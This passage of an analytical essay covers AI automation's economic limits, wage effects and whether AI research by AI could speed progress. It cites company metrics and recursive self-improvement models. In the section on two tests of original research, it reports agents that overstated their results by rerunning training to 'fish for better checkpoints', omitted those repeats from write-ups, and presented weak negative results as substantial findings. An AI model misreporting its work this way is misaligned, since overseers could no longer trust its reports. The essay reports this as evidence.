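A fourfold rise is the most that the economy can gain, however good AI becomes at its half. If AI does 90% of the tasks, ten times as many people work on each of the others, the average falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and output rises a hundredfold. For an automated share s, the general limit is

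output = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Raising AI's share of cognitive tasks from 50% to 90% multiplies output by 25, far more than raising it from zero to 50% does. If the share stopped near half, the economy would therefore miss most of the gain people expect from AGI.

The limit depends heavily on σ, as the table shows.

| σ | Greatest rise in output if AI does half of all tasks | If AI does 90% |
|---|---|---|
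| 0 | 2 times | 10 times |
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 10,000 times |

Published estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1, and there is no limit if σ is 1 or more. The fourfold figure illustrates well how bottlenecks work, but we shouldn't treat it as a prediction.

Real machines also cost something. In Korinek and Suh's model, the economy has a fixed amount of capital K, which here means the number of workers its machines could replace, and a number of workers L. With σ at 0.5,

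output = 1/(s²/K + (1 − s)²/L)

With one machine per worker, automating half of all tasks doubles output, and automating more adds nothing until someone builds more machines. With ten machines per worker, automating half of all tasks raises output 3.6-fold, and automating 90% raises it 11-fold, compared with a hundredfold if machines were unlimited. The more of the work AI can do, the more the gain depends on building enough data centers and other equipment.

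Jones and Tonetti call the remaining tasks "weak links". They calculate that if machines did all the work of today's software perfectly and without limit, US output would rise by only about 2%, because software accounts for about 2% of the economy. Doing the same for cognitive labor, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by 50%. That figure assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they moved to other work and were equally good at it, output would double by the same formula. Spread over ten years, the 50% gain would add about 4 percentage points to ordinary annual growth.

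A permanent stop would also eventually end rapid growth. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which people always do 5% of the tasks. Automating the other 95% raises output 20-fold, but growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the last 5%, about half a percent a year in their calibration. They also calculate what would have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 while existing machines kept improving. This would have eliminated all the growth in US business productivity up to 2023, or just under half of it if ChatGPT's estimate of the pace of automation was twice the true pace.

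Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the same reasoning to physical work. AI could write excellent teaching materials, for example, but many children would still need a classroom and a teacher who keeps order in it. If intelligence and physical work complement each other, each further improvement in intelligence adds less. These bottlenecks would remain after AGI until robots could do the physical tasks.

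### A scenario with half of cognitive work

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this kind to show how different amounts of AI would affect the US economy by 2030. It presents three scenarios without assigning them probabilities, so none is a forecast. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
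|---|---|---|---|
| Share of today's cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor's share of income (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
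| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can handle about 80% by then and that employers use it for 60% of what it can handle. If adoption continued, the share would keep rising even without better models. They also assume that AI more than doubles productivity wherever employers use it, does 90% of its work without a person, and creates no new tasks for people.

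The rise in GDP is far below fourfold partly because half of cognitive work is only about 30% of all work, and automating that share would raise GDP at most about twofold even without frictions. AI in this scenario also still costs a little under half as much as the worker it replaces. Employers need time to build up capital, and an unemployed software engineer can't quickly become an electrician.

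Total labor income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and nearly all of the extra output goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would cover cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else over 20% better off. They note that no government has ever made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology.

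These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. In the extreme scenario, the average wage is 10% higher than without AI in the main version, but 9% lower if investors supply capital less readily and 30% higher if they supply as much as anyone wants at the old rate of return. How quickly employers cut pay matters just as much. With fully flexible wages, pay in cognitive occupations falls by 42% and hardly any extra workers lose their jobs. With very rigid wages, pay rises slightly but unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 24%. The model leaves out advances in robotics, financial crises and the fall in spending when many people lose their jobs at once.

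Charles Jones co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti, but the two papers' results differ greatly. Jones and Tonetti simulate a future in which automation continues along its historical path, and output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would be with constant growth. The extreme scenario reaches 32% by 2030 because AI spreads much faster in it. Economists can use theory to work out what follows from a given pace of automation, but they need evidence about AI to estimate the pace itself.

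### What happens to the jobs that remain

If AI takes over half the tasks in a job, the job may improve and employ as many people as before, or it may stay the same and employ half as many. In May 2026, Anthropic's Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". He meant that the last tenth would expand to fill the working day and make people far more productive. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* examines when this would happen.

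Whether workers keep their jobs depends partly on demand for the service. The apartment manager spends 20 hours a week on tasks AI can do, so with AI she could look after 400 apartments instead of 200. But cheaper management does little to increase the number of apartments in a city, so unless owners want better management, they will need half as many managers. Cheaper legal advice could bring lawyers more clients if many people now go without it because of its price. Even then, if AI did 90% of the work on each case, lawyers would need ten times as many cases to stay fully employed.

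The remaining work can also improve when people have more time for it, which Gans and Avi Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. If the manager had 40 hours for disputes and contractors instead of 20, she might prevent lawsuits and get better prices. Owners would then have a reason to keep her on the same 200 apartments. The effect is strongest where one badly done step, such as a negotiation, can spoil the rest of the work.

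Automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it takes over. If software does an accounting clerk's routine entries, the clerk's job becomes mostly exceptions and problem-solving. Fewer people qualify for it, so wages can rise while employment falls. If AI takes over the most expert part of a job, more people can do what is left, so employment can rise while wages fall. We can't tell which case applies from the percentage of tasks automated.

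### Why wages may rise before they fall

Across the whole economy, automation raises wages at first because machines produce plenty of everything they can make, and human work becomes the scarce ingredient. Later, too many people compete for too few remaining tasks. In Korinek and Suh's model with σ at 0.5 and one unit of labor, the wage is

wage = [output × (1 − s)]²

until machines and people become interchangeable, after which it stays at 1, its level before any automation. The table works this out for two amounts of capital.

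| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 1 machine per worker | Wage with 10 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If machines were plentiful and automation stopped permanently near half of tasks, workers would earn more than three times their original wage. They would be better off than under full automation, unless they also owned some of the machines. If machines were scarce, wages would have risen and then fallen back by the time automation reached half, so rising wages in the early years are weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

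Wages may not rise even if a long tail of tasks is left to humans, because capital also has to grow fast enough to keep labor scarce. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative parameters, wages eventually stagnate if the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by more than about 18% a year. If that share halved every 2.5 years, as the failure rate does in the MIT projection, it would shrink by about 24% a year, which is above that threshold.

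Kording and Marinescu also find that wages rise and then fall in their main simulation, as workers leave cognitive jobs and crowd into physical ones. But if the stock of AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout the automation of cognitive work and then level off. In their model, wages can fall only if the share of people employed in cognitive work falls. Economists could watch that share for an early warning, although a decline would not prove that wages would fall.

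Korinek and Suh's fourth scenario comes closest to a sudden stop partway. AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first because labor is plentiful relative to machines. As investors build more machines, labor becomes scarce again, and wages start to recover around the ninth year, when a worker who lost her job at 56 would be about 65.

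## Whether AI research by AI could supply what scaling lacks

If AI stalls at half of cognitive work, the economy will have years to adjust only if nobody soon finds a method that takes AI further. The researchers looking for such methods now delegate much of their work to AI. Systems that fall short of AGI may still be good enough at AI research to find the missing method, in which case the plateau could be short.

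AI could shorten the search without coming up with the decisive idea. Suppose a team has 50 candidate methods for continual learning, and each takes a week of thought and four weeks of programming and testing. Trying them all takes 250 weeks, almost five years. If agents cut the programming and testing to one week per method, the whole search takes 100 weeks, or just under two years. If they cut it to nothing, the team still needs 50 weeks for the thinking, which was a fifth of the original work but now limits how fast the search can go.

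To speed up research further, AI would have to do the thinking as well, and sceptics argue that this requires the abilities current models lack. A researcher learns over months which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. A model that can't build up lasting judgment as it works would be at a serious disadvantage.

The reply is logically too strong. The programmers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov, and a model that forgets everything between sessions could still work out a training rule that prevents forgetting, though it would have to test the rule. A researcher can test a method for lowering loss on a small model in minutes, whereas a method for learning a job over six months may take six months to test properly. AI research is therefore likely to speed up most where progress is already easy to measure.

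### What the companies measure

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

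In November OpenAI published a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents succeed without help. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also published figures, but the three companies count different things.

| Company | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46% in October, 23% in March | Tasks given to agents, worth 2 to 4 hours of a person's time, that they finished without help |
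| OpenAI | 35% in October, 13% in March | The same for tasks worth 4 to 8 hours |
| Anthropic | 26% in August, under 1% in February | Research and development work, weighted by human working time, that Claude led |
| Google DeepMind | about 12%, reported in October | Code changes that no person had to steer or contribute to |

None of these figures measures the share of AI research that AI can do. OpenAI's figures leave out the work researchers kept for themselves, and they depend on what researchers chose to delegate, which changed during the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers delegated only these two tasks, and monitoring grew from none of the delegated work to 39% of it,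 overall success would rise from 25% to 46% without agents getting better at either task. Agents have almost certainly improved since March, but the doubling doesn't show by how much.

According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when Claude completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. The ratings come partly from Claude itself. If the 26% figure is right, and Claude's part took no time while everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). A larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the other 74%.

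The Rundown AI reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks help from AI probably explains most of the increase. This is the best outside evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research, but METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. Faster progress on clearly defined tasks also doesn't imply faster progress on other tasks.

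Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up from AI. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, yet its internal capability index rose at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on November 29. The two claims could both be true if progress would have slowed without AI's help. But an executive's interview about his own company's products is weaker evidence than an index, and he may have been talking about the weeks after the index ended.

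In a survey of OpenAI's researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to keep their agents. If six people with agents are as good as ten without them, each person does about 1.7 times as much. Answers to a hypothetical question may be quite inaccurate, but the figure is close to METR's.

In the November report's interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. GPT-6.2 Astra is on the steep part of OpenAI's loss curve, so agents may already have contributed to the fall in loss. However, "helped generate" is vague, and OpenAI has not described the insights.

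### Two tests of original research

Outsiders have tested whether agents can do a research project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way to train a model after pretraining. The agents had no internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method people had recently invented in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

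Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Given the same training time, it achieved 15%, and Sol seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best, which Fable 5 described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. Sol's write-up left out the repeats. A company that automated its research with such agents would have to check every result, which would take up some of the time saved.

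Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to build it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks. This weakens the hope that people could supply 50 ideas and agents could reliably test them, because an agent that botches a good idea will report that it doesn't work.

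The comparison with SDPO sets a high bar for the agents, because Epoch AI chose a method that had already succeeded, and most human teams with 3,000 hours of GPU time would not have invented it either. Testing whether agents are worse than ordinary researchers would require giving several human teams the same task. The comparison also relies on a single task, which will need replacing each time new models have been trained on the answer.

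Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a less mechanical standard. They took the research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, extra money for experiments and full web access to write a paper on each question. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions.

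The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions much like the original authors', then tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as substantial findings. They dropped their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

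The agents also made poor use of good advice. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own review never recommended acceptance. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found, but the agents added caveats to the text when they should have redesigned the experiments. So current models can often recognize weak research, but these agents lacked the willingness or ability to start again. Developers might be able to train that, since starting over when the reviews stay bad is simpler to learn than good scientific taste.

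Reviewers may be too harsh when they know that an AI wrote a paper and have already answered its question their own way, and two papers is a tiny sample. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, reproduced nearly all of the failures, and the scores were far from borderline. The study is solid evidence that the models of mid-2026 could not do weeks of open-ended research alone. Neither this study nor Epoch AI's has tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of the ideas behind that model came from Codex, whereas those behind its predecessor came from people.

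### Low apples and high ones

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) offers an explanation of how agents can improve the best existing methods and still not replace researchers. It compares possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly, while agents pick fast but only up to a certain height.

Suppose agents can reach the lowest 60 of 100 apples, and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. That leaves 30 low apples and 20 high ones. Agents quickly pick the 30 and then stop, and running more copies of the same model adds nothing. People go on picking the other 20 at their old pace. When a new model lets agents reach the lowest 80, they pick 10 of those 20 and stop again until the next model. If this is right, agents produce a burst of progress with each new model instead of a permanent speed-up.

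A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible may illustrate the difference between large and small research contributions. By early 2026, entrants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human contribution, Muon, is a new way of adjusting the model's weights. It reduced the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in models with a trillion weights. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each, one by replacing slow code with faster library calls and the other by merging two operations. In a similar project, Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they made training about 11% faster.

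Genewein and colleagues note that the gains in algorithmic efficiency over the past decade came largely from many incremental improvements, with few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer. Agents that can make only the easier improvements could therefore help keep effective compute growing even after hardware progress slows. Whether they could supply continual learning depends on how difficult an advance it requires. Self-distillation may be within their reach soon, while replacing the transformer's whole way of learning is probably among the hardest advances to make.

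The evidence for a low ceiling is also becoming dated. Cunningham and Shetty wrote in the spring of 2026, when agents could contribute the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work on a well-studied problem. They cited Terence Tao's remark that AI had mostly solved the easiest open problems in mathematics. By November, models had settled the matrix multiplication exponent, which experts had worked on for over fifty years. Agents may get further in mathematics than in AI research, because a computer can check the proof behind an algorithm of that kind, while a new training method has no such proof. Still, the ceiling rose so much in eight months that it is a poor guide to what models will be unable to invent in 2028.

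### How strong the loop would have to be

If AI improves AI research, the next model will be better at AI research too. People call this loop recursive self-improvement, but METR (2026) found that some writers use the term for any such feedback and others only for fully autonomous or ever-faster progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask when progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or compute. In their basic model, this happens if

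p + q × r > 1

Here p is how much faster new improvements arrive, in percent, when existing algorithms are 1% more efficient, counting only the effect of past discoveries on later ones. The variables r and q describe the loop through AI, where r is how much a 1% gain in efficiency adds to a model's ability and q is how much 1% more ability speeds up research.

The threshold is 1 because growth is a percentage. If algorithms become twice as efficient and improvements arrive twice as fast, the growth rate stays the same. When ideas get harder to find, p is below 1, and studies of industries from farming to semiconductors estimate that it is well below. In an invented example with p = 0.5, q = 0.8 and r = 0.4, the sum p + qr is 0.82, so each doubling of efficiency makes improvements arrive 1.77 times as fast, and the growth rate falls by about 12%. If better agents raise q to 1.5, the sum is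 1.1, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 7%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the current gain is about 9% a point and rising. The best models gain about 15 points a year, so at 9% a point, research becomes about 3.6 times as productive in a year, short of the roughly eightfold increase needed. They call this calculation rough, and reports of engineers' speed are a doubtful measure of research productivity. According to METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argued that coding agents alone had plausibly made each researcher at Anthropic more than twice as productive. He based this on standard economic assumptions and the fact that Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per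 day as before.

Ramez Naam, who also doubts that benchmark time horizons apply to real work, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) uses the same model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that impressive figures for code and agent use translate into much smaller gains in research, that maintaining the present pace already takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He saw no sign of runaway acceleration.

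His last point has weakened since he wrote in September, because METR's finding of a 1.9-fold speed-up and the companies' loss curves came out in November and December. Some acceleration is now more likely than not, though this evidence doesn't show a runaway loop. His other points stand. Cunningham and colleagues find that the loop falls short by a factor of less than two. The gap between their estimate and his mostly reflects how little anyone knows about q. Companies could narrow it by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and what share of the advances came from AI.

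AI research by AI can end a plateau even if the feedback loop stays below the threshold for an explosion. Naam argues against an explosion, in which AI reaches superintelligence within a year or less, but he still expects very rapid progress. Researchers might need only two or three good ideas to get from AI that can do half of cognitive work to AI that can do all of it. Doubling the pace of research would bring those ideas forward from, say, ten years away to five, even if the pace never increased again.

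The loop could also be strong and still leave most of the remaining work undone. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing training code, from the broad ones that most jobs need. Agents might keep making training more efficient, with each new model better at this than the last, without any of them learning to settle a tenants' dispute. AI companies would then see explosive progress on their internal measures while AI's usefulness in most offices leveled off.

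### Experiments, data and checking

Even a perfect researcher has to run experiments, which need chips. How much this matters depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. The table uses the kind of formula that economists apply to the whole economy. It gives thinking and compute equal weight and holds compute fixed.

| Increase in research labor | Speed of progress if compute is hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | If it is easy to replace (σ = 2) |
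|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 266 times |

In the middle column, a thousand times as many researchers could never do more than double the pace. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate which column is closer to the truth. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If they can, a more efficient training method also reduces the compute needed for experiments, so the loop eases its own shortage. If a method has to be tested at the size of a frontier model, each test may take a large part of the company's chips for weeks.

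OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the important bottlenecks, and compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. It reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than ever before, but they also had much more compute than in 2025.

Checking could become a bottleneck as well. OpenAI released its batch of mathematical results on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, The Rundown AI reports. This happened in mathematics, which has unusually good methods for checking results. When agents propose hundreds of changes to a training recipe, and some rerun experiments until they get a lucky result, people or better monitors have to find the few changes that work.

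Data might also run short, particularly records of skilled work that no program can score. In its note, METR reviews these possible bottlenecks and finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading, but one bottleneck is enough to hold up the whole process if it is real and slow to clear, and the chance that at least one of several is serious is higher than the chance that any particular one is.

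### AGI by way of a method that AI invented

If scaling stalled at 60% of cognitive work in 2029 and an AI system found the method that leads to AGI in 2031, both sides of the argument about scaling would claim to have been right.

In the narrow sense, the sceptics would be, because AGI would have needed a new method. It makes no difference who invented it.

In the wide sense, the answer depends on what the AI discovered, as it does for continual learning. Self-distillation would count as a current approach, but a new learning rule would not, and the sceptics who called for new ideas would be right again. The claim that scaling suffices would be impossible to refute if any invention by a scaled-up model counted as a product of scaling, as some optimists would want. Even a transformer that designed its own replacement would then count as proof that transformers suffice.

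Such an invention would support a different claim, that continuing to scale leads to AGI one way or another. This claim matters more to a government or an investor than whether the final system is a transformer. It would also be hard to confirm, even afterwards. If human researchers were a year from the same idea, scaling brought AGI forward by a year, but if they were thirty years away, scaling was nearly the whole cause. When people and agents work on the same projects, as they did on GPT-6.2 Astra, even the inventors may not be able to tell which was the case.
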